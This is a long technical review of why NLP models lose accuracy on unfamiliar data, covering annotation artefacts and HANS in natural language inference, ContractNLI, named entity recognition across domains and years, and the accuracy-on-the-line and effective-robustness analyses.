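For both MNLI and SNLI, crowd workers read a premise and wrote three hypotheses, one definitely true, one possibly true and one definitely false. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) showed that workers' habits revealed many of the labels. They called the resulting patterns annotation artefacts. Three of them appear in the SNLI hypotheses for the premise "A woman selling bamboo sticks talking to two men on a loading dock."

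| Label | Hypothesis | Habit |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | "There are at least three people on a loading dock." | Make the premise more general |
| Neutral | "A woman is selling bamboo sticks to help provide for her family." | Add a purpose |
| Contradiction | "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks." | Add a negation |

To measure how much these habits reveal about the label, Gururangan and colleagues trained fastText, a simple classifier based on single words and pairs of neighbouring words, to predict it from the hypothesis alone. The classifier was right on 67.0% of SNLI and 53.9% of MNLI, compared with 34.3% and 35.4% for always giving the same label.

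The classifier has to combine many weak clues, because even the most common of the five words most closely associated with contradiction in MNLI appears in only 7.6% of contradictions. Words such as "nobody" and "never" suggest contradiction, general words such as "animal" and "outdoors" suggest entailment, and "because" suggests neutral. Length is also a clue, since about half of the SNLI hypotheses with 12 or more tokens are neutral. Some of these patterns may come from the instructions given to workers. SNLI's guidelines used "There are animals outdoors" as an example of a hypothesis entailed by a premise about two dogs running through a field.

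Models that see both sentences may use the same clues. Gururangan and colleagues divided each test set into easy examples, which fastText had labelled correctly, and hard ones. The best of three models from before BERT scored 93.4% on the easy part of SNLI and 72.7% on the hard part, and 87.6% and 64.1% on MNLI. Guessing would get about a third right, so the model did compare the sentences to some extent. Newer models lose much less on the hard examples. On the hard part of MNLI, that 2018 model scored 13 points below its overall score, while the best model that Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned lost only 3 points.

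Some words in SNLI still give away the label. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) again lists "not", "nobody" and "never" as signs of contradiction. NLI data written by large language models instead of crowd workers has a similar problem. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports that classifiers that see only the hypothesis also do well on such data.

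### Word overlap

Other patterns involve both sentences. An easy way to write an entailed hypothesis is to delete words from the premise. In SNLI, 8.8% of entailed hypotheses use only words from their premise, compared with 0.2% of the others. A model could therefore learn to label a hypothesis as entailed whenever all its words appear in the premise.

*Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) introduced HANS, a challenge set that tests whether models follow this rule or two narrower versions of it.

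| Rule of thumb | Premise | Hypothesis that does not follow |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap: any sentence made from the premise's words is true | "The doctor was paid by the actor." | "The doctor paid the actor." |
| Subsequence: any unbroken run of the premise's words is true | "The doctor near the actor danced." | "The actor danced." |
| Constituent: any complete clause or phrase in the premise is true | "If the artist slept, the actor ran." | "The artist slept." |

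For each of the three rules, HANS has five templates on which the rule gives the right answer and five on which it gives the wrong one. Each template produces 1,000 sentence pairs with different words, for a total of 30,000. The only labels are entailment and non-entailment, so random guessing scores 50%.

They then trained BERT and three older models on MNLI. All four scored almost perfectly on pairs where the rules work and mostly below 10% on pairs where they fail. BERT correctly rejected 39% of hypotheses such as "The actor saw the doctor" for the premise "The actor and the doctor saw the artist". It rejected none of those that swap subject and object, such as "The lawyer called the judge" for "The judge called the lawyer".

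Testing on MNLI doesn't reveal this weakness because pairs that contradict the lexical overlap rule are very rare there. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen found 2,158 MNLI training pairs that support the rule and 261 that contradict it. The rule is therefore right on 89% of the pairs it applies to, and the exceptions are less than 0.1% of the 392,702 training pairs. At that rate, a model that got every exception wrong would lose less than 0.1 percentage points of accuracy. About half of the exceptions have a negation in the premise but not in the hypothesis, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model can learn these as a special case and keep the overlap rule for everything else.

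Yuan and colleagues suspect that shortcuts such as word overlap cause the V-shaped relation they found between MNLI scores and scores on the new NLI datasets.

### Identical training, different results

A BERT model's score on HANS also depends heavily on chance. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned the same pretrained BERT on MNLI 100 times. The runs differed only in the starting weights of the small added layer and the order of the training examples.

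| Test data | Lowest accuracy | Highest accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 83.6% | 84.8% |
| HANS, all pairs that break the lexical overlap rule | 5% | 55% |
| HANS, only pairs that swap subject and object | 0% | 66% |

On MNLI, pairs of models gave the same label to 93.1% of the examples on average. All 100 models were wrong on the same 526 of the 9,815 examples, though some of those seem to be mislabeled in the dataset.

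A model that uses word order and one that ignores it do almost equally well on MNLI, so small chance differences in training can determine which kind a run produces. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes follow-up work that divided the 100 models into two groups. One group used sentence structure with some success, while the other treated sentences much like unordered collections of words. The groups lie in separate basins, which are regions of low-loss weight settings separated by higher loss. Comparing two training methods on HANS therefore requires many runs of each.

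### Rare counterexamples in the training data

Models can learn from exceptions to the overlap rule even when these are very rare. Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, counted 727 MNLI pairs whose hypothesis uses only the premise's words but does not follow from it. (This is more than the 261 that McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen found, probably because the two groups matched words differently.)

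Tu and colleagues removed non-entailed pairs from the training data, starting with those that had the most overlap. After they removed 6.4% of the data, most of the pretrained models scored close to 50% on HANS, no better than models without pretraining. Removing the same number of pairs at random did not lower the scores. Pretraining had therefore helped the models learn a pattern from a few examples, but had not taught them to handle one that was missing from the fine-tuning data.

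Models take longer to learn from rare examples. BERT-base stopped improving on MNLI after about three passes over the data, but kept improving on HANS until about the tenth. When Tu and colleagues trained it for up to 20 passes, it averaged 62.5% on HANS, compared with 53.8% in the original study. RoBERTa-large reached 77.1%, but always answering "entailment" scores 50%. If RoBERTa-large labelled all the entailed pairs correctly, it was right on only about 54% of the others.

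The number of exceptions a model needs depends on the pattern. PAWS, a challenge set for paraphrase detection, has pairs such as "Are all dogs smart or can some be dumb?" and "Are all dogs dumb or can some be smart?" Its usual training set, QQP, includes 247 pairs with the same words but different meanings. No pretrained model that Tu and colleagues tested scored more than 43% on PAWS. When they trained models directly on about 12,000 examples from each challenge set, the models quickly reached 100% on HANS but struggled to reach 90% on PAWS. PAWS sentences are more than twice as long as those in HANS and have more complex grammar.

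### Shifts between genres

Models lose little when only the genre changes within MNLI. Hendrycks and colleagues trained BERT-base on the telephone conversations in MNLI. It scored 81.4% on telephone conversations, 82.3% on letters and 80.8% on face-to-face conversations. These changes of about a point are in line with the average drop of 1.5 points that Calderon and colleagues found.

A model can have such small losses without comparing meanings. The fastText classifier, which never saw a premise, scored 52.3% on the MNLI test set of genres missing from the training data, only 1.6 points less than on familiar genres. The clues in the hypotheses carry over almost unchanged across genres.

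### ANLI and WANLI

ANLI is a dataset of examples that models get wrong. *Adversarial NLI* (2019) describes its three rounds of collection, in which people wrote hypotheses meant to make a model choose the wrong label. Most of the premises came from Wikipedia. A new model was trained after each round, so later writers faced a stronger one.

The BOSS model scored 36.2% on ANLI, close to the one-third expected from guessing. But ANLI, like DynaSent, was built from examples that earlier models got wrong, so even a fairly capable model with similar weaknesses can score near chance. It is also hard to tell from an overall score what went wrong. *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset* (Williams, Thrush and Kiela, 2020) therefore labels the examples in all three development sets by the kinds of inference they require, so that researchers can see which kinds a model gets wrong.

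*WANLI* (2022) identified difficult patterns in MNLI and used GPT-3 to write new pairs with those patterns, which crowd workers then revised and labelled. WANLI's sentences are about as long as MNLI's, and the two datasets' premises are very similar by SimCSE's measure, yet the BOSS model lost 26 points on WANLI. Unfamiliar topics are therefore unlikely to be the main cause. It is more likely that the model did worse because patterns that are uncommon in MNLI are common in WANLI.

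### ContractNLI

For *ContractNLI*, Koreeda and Manning (2021) collected 607 non-disclosure agreements and wrote 17 hypotheses, such as "Some obligations of Agreement may survive termination." They paired every contract with all 17 hypotheses, using the entire contract as the premise. The label records whether the contract entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does not mention the matter.

The BOSS model scored 37.1% on this dataset, below the 46.3% of both T5-3B and T0-3B, which Yuan and colleagues had not fine-tuned. *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lists 968 entailments, 220 contradictions and 903 cases of "not mentioned" in the test set. Always answering "entailment" would therefore score 968/2,091 = 46.29%, which matches the scores of T5-3B and T0-3B to two decimal places. Those two models almost certainly gave that answer every time, so their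 scores are no evidence that they could read contracts.

The fine-tuned model also did worse than always answering "not mentioned", which would score 43.2%. It probably answered "contradiction" too often. Only about a tenth of the pairs have that label, and a program that ignored the contracts and gave that answer between a fifth and a quarter of the time would also score about 37%.

The length of the contracts probably contributes to the loss. Those in the test set average about 1,700 words, and Koreeda and Manning report that 86% of the contracts are longer than 512 tokens, the most that BERT can process at once. A model limited to the first 512 tokens would see less than a quarter of an average contract and would often miss the relevant clause. Missing text can't be the whole explanation, though, because the natural answer when the clause is missing is "not mentioned", and giving that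 answer every time scores more than 37%. The model had also been trained on premises of about a sentence, so it had no practice in finding the relevant sentence in a long document.

Models can learn to handle long contracts. Koreeda and Manning divided each contract into overlapping pieces and trained models to find the relevant passages as well as predict the label. Their version of BERT-large reached 87.5%, 50 points higher than the BOSS model. Better reading of the contracts explains only part of that gap. Every contract is tested against the same hypotheses, so a program could score 67.4% without looking at a contract by giving each hypothesis its most common label.

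Newer models do well without being fine-tuned on contracts. Zhang and colleagues prompted several models with the full text and all 17 hypotheses. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 83.2%, Claude Sonnet 5 scored 82.4% and GPT-6 Astra scored 81.8%, although these models may have seen the dataset during training. In a separate analysis, the performance of three prompted language models did not consistently decline as contracts got longer.

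Some of the remaining errors recur even when the form of the request changes. Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-6 Astra on 30 contract and hypothesis pairs, asking about each pair 12 times in varying forms. On six pairs, the model gave the same wrong label all 12 times. It may have misread these pairs, or a careful reader might dispute their official labels.

### Which test sets still challenge fine-tuned models

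Gupta and colleagues examined how many of the field's usual robustness tests were still difficult. They fine-tuned 19 models, with 60 million to 13 billion weights, and tested them on combinations of training and test data from papers published between 2020 and 2022. For 14 combinations with an ordinary out-of-distribution test set, at least one model scored over 90% on familiar data and no more than 3 points lower on the new data. They concluded that further work on those combinations would teach researchers little about robustness.

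Several NLI challenge sets remained difficult. The table shows the best score on each set among models that scored at least 85% on familiar data. A negative gap means the model did better on the challenge set.

| Challenge set | Best accuracy | Gap from familiar data |
|---|---|---|
| ANLI, round 1 | 66.0 | 26.1 |
| ANLI, round 2 | 53.5 | 38.6 |
| ANLI, round 3 | 49.6 | 42.5 |
| HANS, subsequence | 70.3 | 21.9 |
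| HANS, constituent | 71.2 | 21.1 |
| HANS, lexical overlap | 98.9 | −6.8 |
| SNLI CAD (pairs that people edited to change the label) | 82.9 | 9.2 |
| SNLI, hard examples | 85.5 | 6.6 |
| MNLI, hard examples | 88.4 | 3.0 |
| Breaking NLI (simple inferences about word meaning) | 97.9 | −6.7 |

At least one model had nearly solved the lexical overlap part of HANS, where the 100 BERT models varied most, but the other two parts were still hard. Gupta and colleagues also list a best score of 98.9% for HANS as a whole, but this conflicts with the best scores for its three equally large parts, which average only 80%.

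Better training data may help. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned T5-11B on WANLI and found no large drop on any part of HANS, on SNLI CAD or on the hard SNLI examples. However, they measured drops from the model's score on WANLI itself, which was only 78.3%, so this standard was easier to meet.

*Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned a newer open model, OLMo2 32B, on only 128 MNLI examples, and it still had trouble with these sets. The model averaged 87.4% on MNLI, 68.3% on ANLI and 61.5% on HANS; guessing would score 50% on each. These figures are hard to compare with the table above because the training set was small and the chance level is different. The paper also found that success on one NLI test set does not reliably predict success on another.

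### Missing understanding or unusual data?

Researchers disagree about what a low score on a challenge set means. It could show that a model never learned to compare meanings and that its high score on MNLI is misleading. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen's main evidence for this is the pattern of errors on HANS. Crowd workers also found HANS difficult, averaging 76%, while three linguists averaged 97%. But the crowd workers were about equally accurate on entailed and non-entailed pairs, while BERT got nearly all the entailed pairs right and most of the others wrong. Such one-sided errors would result from following the overlap rules, not from confusion about odd sentences.

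The opposing view is that challenge sets contain unusual data, so results on them are weak evidence of how models perform in ordinary use. HANS includes sentences such as "The lawyer by the actor ran", which few people would write. Gupta and colleagues warn that challenge sets may not reflect typical shifts such as a change of genre, and want researchers to state which kind of shift they are testing. Hendrycks and colleagues chose natural shifts for their tests because adversarial examples often have little to do with real-world performance.

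McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen also ran an experiment that helps distinguish between these explanations. They added 30,000 new pairs built like those in HANS to the MNLI training data, enlarging it by about 8%. BERT then did very well on HANS and scored 84.4% on MNLI, compared with 84.1% before. The same network could therefore learn to use word order in NLI, but it had lacked enough training examples in which word order mattered.

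However, the new training did not always teach a general rule. When the researchers left some sentence types out of the added data, BERT still did well on withheld sentences that began with adverbs such as "certainly", but it scored 0% on withheld passive sentences whose hypotheses were true. The added data still included many passives with false hypotheses, so BERT had probably learned a new shortcut, which was to reject any hypothesis that came with a passive premise.

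HANS is therefore good evidence that models trained on MNLI often rely on overlap instead of sentence structure. It does not show how many errors this causes elsewhere, because that depends on how often overlap is misleading in the new text. In MNLI, overlap is misleading in fewer than two pairs in a thousand, even by Tu and colleagues' higher count. Relying on it could cause more errors in contracts, where "the buyer shall pay the supplier" and "the supplier shall pay the buyer" use the same words for opposite obligations. A developer could estimate the risk by collecting high-overlap pairs from the new text and checking how many the model gets wrong.

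## Why do named entity recognisers lose accuracy on new text?

In BOSS, a DeBERTa model trained to find names in Wikipedia sentences lost 11 points of F1 on news, 32 on company filings and 34 on social media. Part of the loss comes from unfamiliar names, missing capitals and odd layouts in the new text. Another part comes from annotators who sort the same names into different types, so an answer that was right on Wikipedia counts as an error elsewhere. The age of the training data matters much less, and some recognisers trained on news from 1996 do as well on news from 2020.

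### Labelling one word at a time

A recogniser labels every token using the BIO scheme, in which B marks the first token of an entity, I marks each later token in it, and O marks a token outside any entity. B and I also carry a type, so "Luis Figo" becomes B-person, I-person. Without the B, a list such as "Luis Figo Raul Gonzalez" would look like one long name. Few-NERD, the training set in BOSS, has eight types, so the model chooses between 17 labels for each token: a B and an I for each type, plus O.

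Since an entity counts only if its boundaries and type are both right, F1 can be written as

F1 = 2 × correct entities / (true entities + predicted entities)

Suppose a text has ten names and a model gets nine right. If it misses the tenth, its F1 is 18/19, or 95%. If it finds the tenth but leaves out the person's first name or picks the wrong type, its F1 is 18/20, or 90%. The near miss lowers F1 about twice as much because it counts as two errors, a missed name and a false one.

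The invented sentence below shows three ways in which a model trained on Few-NERD could go wrong on a social media post.

| Token | Correct label | Model's label |
|---|---|---|
| Wren | B-person | O |
| Abara | I-person | B-person |
| watched | O | O |
| joker | B-art | O |
| at | O | O |
| the | O | O |
| Odeon | B-location | B-building |

"Wren" is also an ordinary word, and the first word of a sentence usually has a capital anyway. A model that has never seen the name could easily leave "Wren" out and get the boundary wrong. The film title "joker" has no capital, although titles in Wikipedia almost always do. The Odeon is a cinema, which counts as a building in Few-NERD, but the social media dataset has no such type, so its annotators would probably choose location. The model has found part of one name and all of another, but its F1 is zero because neither answer has both the right boundary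 and the right type.

### Different lists of types

| Dataset | Text | Types | Similarity to Few-NERD | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few-NERD | Wikipedia | Person, location, organisation, building, art, product, event, miscellaneous | 100 | 79.9 |
| CoNLL | Reuters news | Person, location, organisation, miscellaneous | 74 | 69.1 |
| E-NER | US company filings | The same four as CoNLL, reduced from seven | 42 | 48.0 |
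| WNUT | Twitter, Reddit, YouTube, StackExchange | Person, location, corporation, group, product, creative work | 46 | 45.5 |

To compare these datasets, Yuan and colleagues had to match their entity types. For WNUT, they relabelled corporations and groups as organisations, and creative works as art. They left CoNLL unchanged because Few-NERD has types with the same four names.

"Miscellaneous" covers different things in CoNLL and Few-NERD. In CoNLL it includes any name that isn't a person, location or organisation, such as a sports event or a film. Few-NERD has separate types for events and art, so a model that correctly learned from it to call the World Cup an event would be marked wrong on CoNLL.

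Differences between the lists of types could explain most of the loss on news. In *Do CoNLL-2003 Named Entity Taggers Still Work Well in 2023?*, Liu and Ritter (2022) count 702 miscellaneous entities among the 5,648 in CoNLL's test set, or about 12%. In the worst case, if the BOSS model mislabelled all of these and otherwise did as well as on Wikipedia, it would score about 0.88 × 79.9 = 70, close to its actual 69.1.

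It is unclear whether the datasets label events and films differently. Yuan and colleagues write that they reduced every dataset to CoNLL's four types when choosing test sets, and used Few-NERD's eight types in their main experiments. The scores from the two stages are identical to two decimal places, so both stages probably used the same types. If they used CoNLL's four, events and films were labelled miscellaneous in every dataset and the labels did not conflict.

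CoNLL's layout could also cause errors. Liu and Ritter found that 71 of the 231 articles in its test set are mostly tables, such as sports results and betting odds, and that these articles contain more than half of the names of people and organisations. A typical line is "1. Jesper Ronnback ( Sweden ) 25.76 points", which doesn't look much like a Wikipedia sentence. In a table of football odds, "Barcelona" means the club, not the city, but the rest of the line may contain only numbers.

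The rejected test set CrossNER shows that similar text isn't enough for a high score. Like Few-NERD, it comes from Wikipedia, and its similarity to Few-NERD is 87, but the model scored 66.6 on it, slightly less than on news. CrossNER's specialist topics, which include music and artificial intelligence, may have lowered the score. The way Yuan and colleagues matched entity types may have lowered it too. In the eight-type version, they counted songs and books as art, but albums and magazines as products.

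### Legal text

The legal test set comes from *E-NER* (Au, Lampos and Cox, 2022). It consists of annotated documents that companies filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, including quarterly reports and announcements of significant events (*Natural Language Processing for the Legal Domain*, 2024). Its sentences average about 35 words, compared with 24 in Few-NERD and 13 in CoNLL.

*DALE* (2023) lists seven types for this dataset: location, person, business, government, court, legislation and miscellaneous. Yuan and colleagues used a version with four types and write that it labels all legal entities as miscellaneous. That label fits laws reasonably well, but a model trained on Wikipedia would probably label a court as an organisation, and the scoring would then count a correctly found name as an error.

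The entity types alone could explain DeBERTa's fall from 79.9 to 48.0 only if they turned about 40% of its correct answers into errors. That seems a lot for filings that also name many people, places and businesses, unless the four-type version treats businesses as legal entities too. T5-3B, a text-to-text model trained on the same Wikipedia data, scored 56.6 on the legal set with the same labels, so at least 8.6 of DeBERTa's 31.9 lost points seem avoidable without any training on legal labels. The rest could come from the types, the long sentences or the unfamiliar names, and Yuan and colleagues don't report the scores for each type that would separate these causes.

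Other legal datasets differ even more from Few-NERD. Kalamkar, Agarwal and colleagues (2022), in *Named Entity Recognition in Indian court judgments*, labelled 46,545 entities with 14 types, which split people into petitioners, respondents, judges, lawyers, witnesses and others. No conversion table can map Few-NERD's "person" to the right type, because that depends on the person's role in the case.

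### Remembering names and reading context

A recogniser can classify a name using the name itself or the words around it. For example, "Nicholas" is usually a person, and in "The CEO of X resigned", X must be an organisation. In *Interpretability Analysis for Named Entity Recognition to Understand System Predictions*, Agarwal, Yang and colleagues (2020) trained separate versions of BERT on CoNLL to use the name, the surrounding words, or both. They computed F1 over single tokens, which is more lenient than scoring whole names.

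| What the model could use | F1 on CoNLL news | F1 on Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| The word and its context | 92.5 | 75.2 |
| The word alone | 80.3 | 58.0 |
| The context alone | 51.6 | 52.2 |

On news, a model that saw only the word did far better than one that saw only the context. On Wikipedia, the word-only model lost 22 points and the context-only model lost nothing, so most of the loss seems to come from the names. A table of each word's most common label in the training data scored 67.7 on news but only 39.8 on Wikipedia.

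Knowledge of context doesn't always transfer. An older type of network, built on fixed word vectors, fell from 59.8 to 30.2 when it could use only context. Context also can't always reveal a name's type. Agarwal and colleagues took sentences that the older context-only network had got wrong and showed them to people with the name hidden. In most cases, people couldn't work out the type either.

In *A Rigorous Study on Named Entity Recognition*, Lin, Lu and colleagues (2020) tested how much a model depends on names having a familiar form. They used ACE2005, a collection in which 58% of the test mentions also appear in the training data, and trained BERT on three versions of it:

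1. With the original names, BERT's F1 was 81.8.
2. They replaced each name with a random string of words, using the same string every time the name appeared. "Putin", for example, became "the united" throughout. F1 fell to 62.3.
3. They gave every single mention its own random string, so that memorising names was useless. F1 fell to 51.6.

In the second version, BERT still did well on strings it had seen in training, but its recall on unseen ones fell to 47%, from 79% with the original names. It had therefore been recognising many new names by their form, such as a first name followed by a surname. Form helps little with film titles, which can be almost any phrase.

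More surprisingly, BERT's recall on unseen strings was higher in the third version, at 54%, than in the second. Lin and colleagues conclude that when names repeat often, a model memorises them and relies less on context. News data may encourage this, because the same countries and politicians appear repeatedly.

### Social media

Online posts mention many names that never appear in old news stories. In *Contextualized Embeddings in Named-Entity Recognition*, Taillé, Guigue and Gallinari (2020) trained a recogniser on news text from CoNLL and tested it on both CoNLL and online posts from WNUT. They removed the WNUT entity types that have no equivalent in CoNLL, so differences in entity types can explain little of the result. They kept BERT's weights fixed and trained another network on its vectors, so full fine-tuning might give somewhat different scores.

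| Name in the test set | Share of CoNLL | F1 on CoNLL | Share of WNUT | F1 on WNUT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Also in the training data, with the same type | 52% | 95.7 | 7% | 57.4 |
| Shares a word with a training name of the same type | 20% | 88.8 | 14% | 56.3 |
| New | 28% | 82.2 | 78% | 32.4 |
| All | 100% | 90.5 | 100% | 37.6 |

New names are harder in both datasets, and WNUT has far more of them, but the difference in mix explains only 6 or 7 of the 53 lost points. If the model had kept its CoNLL score in each row and only the shares had changed, it would have scored about 84 on WNUT. The model also lost 38 points on names it had seen in training, so something about the posts themselves must make names harder to recognise. Missing capitals and short, informal sentences are likely reasons.

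WNUT is also hard for a model trained on it. The same kind of recogniser scored only 57.0 after training on WNUT's small training set, so the target drop is about 19 points. Taillé and colleagues found that the model trained on WNUT also did much better on new names than the one trained on news (53.9 compared with 32.4).

CoNLL can make a model look better at handling new names than it is. *Generalisation in Named Entity Recognition* (2017), a study of older recognisers, points out that CoNLL has many cricket reports, in which different players' names appear in almost the same context. A model that has learned the pattern of a scorecard can find a new cricketer's name there, even if it can't find new names in a conversation.

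### Do recognisers go out of date?

Names change over time, so a recogniser trained on old text might get steadily worse. To test this, Liu and Ritter collected Reuters articles from 5 to 7 December 2020, because nearly all the original CoNLL test articles date from the same three days in 1996. They followed the original labelling rules closely. As a check, they relabelled some of the old articles, and their labels agreed with the originals at an F1 of 95.5.

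They then trained more than 20 models on the original CoNLL training data. The table shows some of the results.

| Model | F1 on 1996 news | F1 on 2020 news |
|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM-CRF, a network from 2016 with fixed word vectors | 91.0 | 72.6 |
| ELMo, an early pretrained model | 92.4 | 87.1 |
| BERT-large | 91.8 | 89.9 |
| RoBERTa-large | 92.7 | 93.3 |
| T5-3B | 92.6 | 93.2 |

All five models learned the task from the same old articles, yet the first lost 18 points and the last two lost nothing, so training on old labels doesn't make a loss unavoidable. Liu and Ritter also checked whether developers had tuned their models too closely to the old test set. They divided the original articles into new training and test sets, and most of the models that had lost accuracy on the 2020 news did slightly better on the new test set. Such tuning is therefore unlikely to explain the loss.

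Liu and Ritter think the main cause is the age of the pretraining text. When they pretrained ELMo again on news from 2016 to 2019, its score on the 2020 articles rose from 87.1 to 90.8. The evidence for RoBERTa is weaker. They made 13 versions of it, each with extra pretraining on news from a different year from 2007 to 2019. The correlation between the year and the change in F1 from old to new articles was 0.55, but only about 0.3 without 2019. All 13 versions scored between 92.7 and 93.3 on the 2020 articles, so the year made little practical difference.

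In *Temporal Effects on Pre-trained Models for Language Processing Tasks*, Agarwal and Nenkova (2021) used 2,000 tweets from each year from 2014 to 2019. A RoBERTa model trained on the 2014 tweets scored 67.5 on tweets from 2015, 67.8 on tweets from 2018 and 77.8 on tweets from 2019. RoBERTa models trained on later years also scored about 10 points higher on 2019 tweets than on 2018 tweets, so the 2019 tweets were probably easier.

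Newer training data still helped. On the 2019 tweets, a model trained on tweets from 2018 scored 80.0, about 2 points more than the one trained on tweets from 2014. A user who checked only whether the old model's score was falling would have missed this gain. Agarwal and Nenkova also had models label newer tweets, then trained on those labels. For named entities, this worked even better than training on new human labels.

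Pretraining seems to provide most of the protection against this loss of accuracy. A network that started with random word vectors and learned only from 2014 tweets fell from 21.8 on 2015 tweets to 10.1 on 2019 tweets. But Agarwal and Nenkova doubt that the date of the pretraining text matters much, because models using two sets of word vectors made before most of the tweets were written did not decline significantly either. They suggest that the amount of pretraining text and the design of the model matter more. Liu and Ritter's ELMo experiment is better evidence on the effect of the date, since it changed the pretraining text and kept the design the same.

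### Why T5 did badly in BOSS

T5-3B scored 46.8 on Few-NERD in BOSS, against 79.9 for DeBERTa, although both trained on the full dataset. Yuan and colleagues say there was no standard way to prompt a model like T5-3B for this task. Their template puts a short task name before the sentence and leaves a gap for the model to fill with the answer.

Liu and Ritter's results suggest that this format, not T5 itself, was the problem. They trained T5 to copy the sentence and write a tag giving the entity type before and after each name. With this method, T5-3B did as well as RoBERTa-large, and even T5-small, with 60 million weights, scored 88.9 on the old CoNLL test. Copying the sentence keeps each name in its place, so the model can choose the labels in order, much as an encoder does. The two experiments used different training data and entity types, but these differences are unlikely to explain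 such a large gap.

In BOSS, T5-3B averaged 46.6 on the three new datasets, only 0.2 points below its similarly poor score on Few-NERD, the dataset it was fine-tuned on. DeBERTa's score fell far more, but it still averaged higher than T5-3B on the new datasets.

Generative models could still do worse than encoders in late 2024. *GerPS-Compare* (Bachinger, Unger and colleagues, 2024) compared ways of finding ten types of text in German regulations on public administration. Models that choose from a fixed list of labels did better than a generative model, which did about as well as hand-written rules. Bachinger and colleagues think this is because the ten types vary so much in meaning and grammar. The result covers one specialised task and predates the much stronger generative models of 2025 and 2026.

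A model that is given a description of each entity type could avoid some of the conflicts between datasets. If the description of locations included cinemas, the model could label the Odeon correctly without retraining. A description would help less with a film title in lower case, because the model would still have to recognise it as a title.

### Opinions about laptops and waiters

Aspect-based sentiment analysis is also a word-labelling task. In "The battery is great but the keyboard feels cheap", a model has to mark "battery" as a feature the writer likes and "keyboard" as one the writer dislikes. It can use BIO labels for this, with the opinion in place of the entity type. This task had the largest average losses in the benchmark by Calderon and colleagues.

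The terms name parts of the product or business being reviewed, so only a few general ones, such as "price" and "service", apply to both laptops and restaurants. News and Wikipedia, by contrast, mention many of the same countries, companies and famous people.

The form of the word gives little help either. A model can often guess that an unfamiliar capitalised word is a name, but the spelling of "dessert" doesn't mark it as a feature of a restaurant. In this way "dessert" resembles the random strings in Lin and colleagues' experiment, where BERT did poorly on anything it had not seen in training. The context gives some clues, since "the ___ was terrible" fits both waiters and keyboards, but it also fits the weather, which may not be something the restaurant provides.

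Recognising words of praise and complaint doesn't make up for this, because a model that classifies "terrible" correctly still scores nothing if it fails to mark "waiter".

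## Does a better score on familiar data predict a better score on unfamiliar data?

A developer choosing between fine-tuned models often has labelled test data only from the training source. Picking the model with the best in-distribution (ID) score makes sense if that model is also likely to do best on out-of-distribution (OOD) data, as it is in most published comparisons. For some image datasets, the ID score predicts the OOD score almost exactly. The relationship is less regular for text, and it can reverse when models rely on a shortcut that works on the ID data but causes errors on the OOD data.

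### Accuracy on the line

The clearest evidence comes from image classifiers. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models, from simple nearest-neighbour methods to large neural networks, and plotted each model's accuracy on unfamiliar data against its accuracy on familiar data. In one test, 1,060 models learned to recognise objects in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. When their scores on CIFAR-10.2, a newer collection made in much the same way, were plotted against their CIFAR-10 scores, the points fell very close to a straight line. R² was 0.997, meaning the line accounted for 99.7% of the variation. For models tested on satellite photographs from later years than their training data, R² was 0.984. Changing a model's settings, the length of its training or the number of training examples only moved it along the line.

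The line is this straight only after a change of scale. Miller and colleagues converted each accuracy to its probit, which is the point on a standard bell curve with that share of the area to its left. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 98% becomes 2. The relation is then

probit(OOD accuracy) = a × probit(ID accuracy) + b

If a = 1 and b = −0.5, a model with 84% ID accuracy has 69% OOD accuracy, and one with 98% has 94%. The source drop is 15 points for the first model and about 4 for the second, even though both are on the same line.

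Miller and colleagues offer a simple theory of why such lines appear. Suppose the inputs of two classes form round clouds in a space with many dimensions, centred on μ and −μ and with spread σ. A linear classifier with weights θ then has

probit(accuracy) = θ·μ / (σ|θ|)

Now suppose that in the new data the centres are α times as far out, the spread is γ times as large, and each centre has moved in a random direction. In a space with many dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to θ, so the move hardly matters. Every classifier's probit is multiplied by α/γ, so all the classifiers fall on one line.

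The argument fails if someone who knows the classifiers chooses the direction of the shift, because the shift can then hurt some classifiers far more than others. ANLI and DynaSent are similar cases, because their builders looked for examples that particular models got wrong. The theory therefore gives more reason to expect scores to fall on a line for natural shifts than for challenge sets.

Under natural shifts, too, ID accuracy can fail to predict accuracy on unfamiliar data. Among models with 95% ID accuracy, accuracy on tissue images from a hospital not in the training data ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95%.

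### Effective robustness

If models that score better on familiar data usually score better on unfamiliar data too, a high score on unfamiliar data alone doesn't show that a model is unusually robust. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of one model whose accuracy drops from 80% on familiar data to 75% on unfamiliar data, and another whose accuracy drops from 90% to 76%. The second model is more accurate on the unfamiliar data, even though it loses 14 percentage points and the first loses only 5.

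Their solution is to compare each model with the line. If β(x) is the OOD accuracy of ordinary models whose ID accuracy is x, then

effective robustness = OOD accuracy − β(ID accuracy)

If the line predicts 70% for the first model and 78% for the second (invented figures), their effective robustness is +5 and −2 points.

A method can raise effective robustness and still lower a model's accuracy on unfamiliar data. Some of the image models were trained to withstand tiny, deliberately misleading changes to pixels. On a test that uses the worst of several neighbouring video frames, they were 6.7 points above the line on average. But for one common type of network, this training lowered accuracy on the same test by an average of 8.5 points. The models were above the line because their ID accuracy had fallen so far that the line predicted even lower scores. Taori and colleagues therefore also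 report how much a method changes OOD accuracy.

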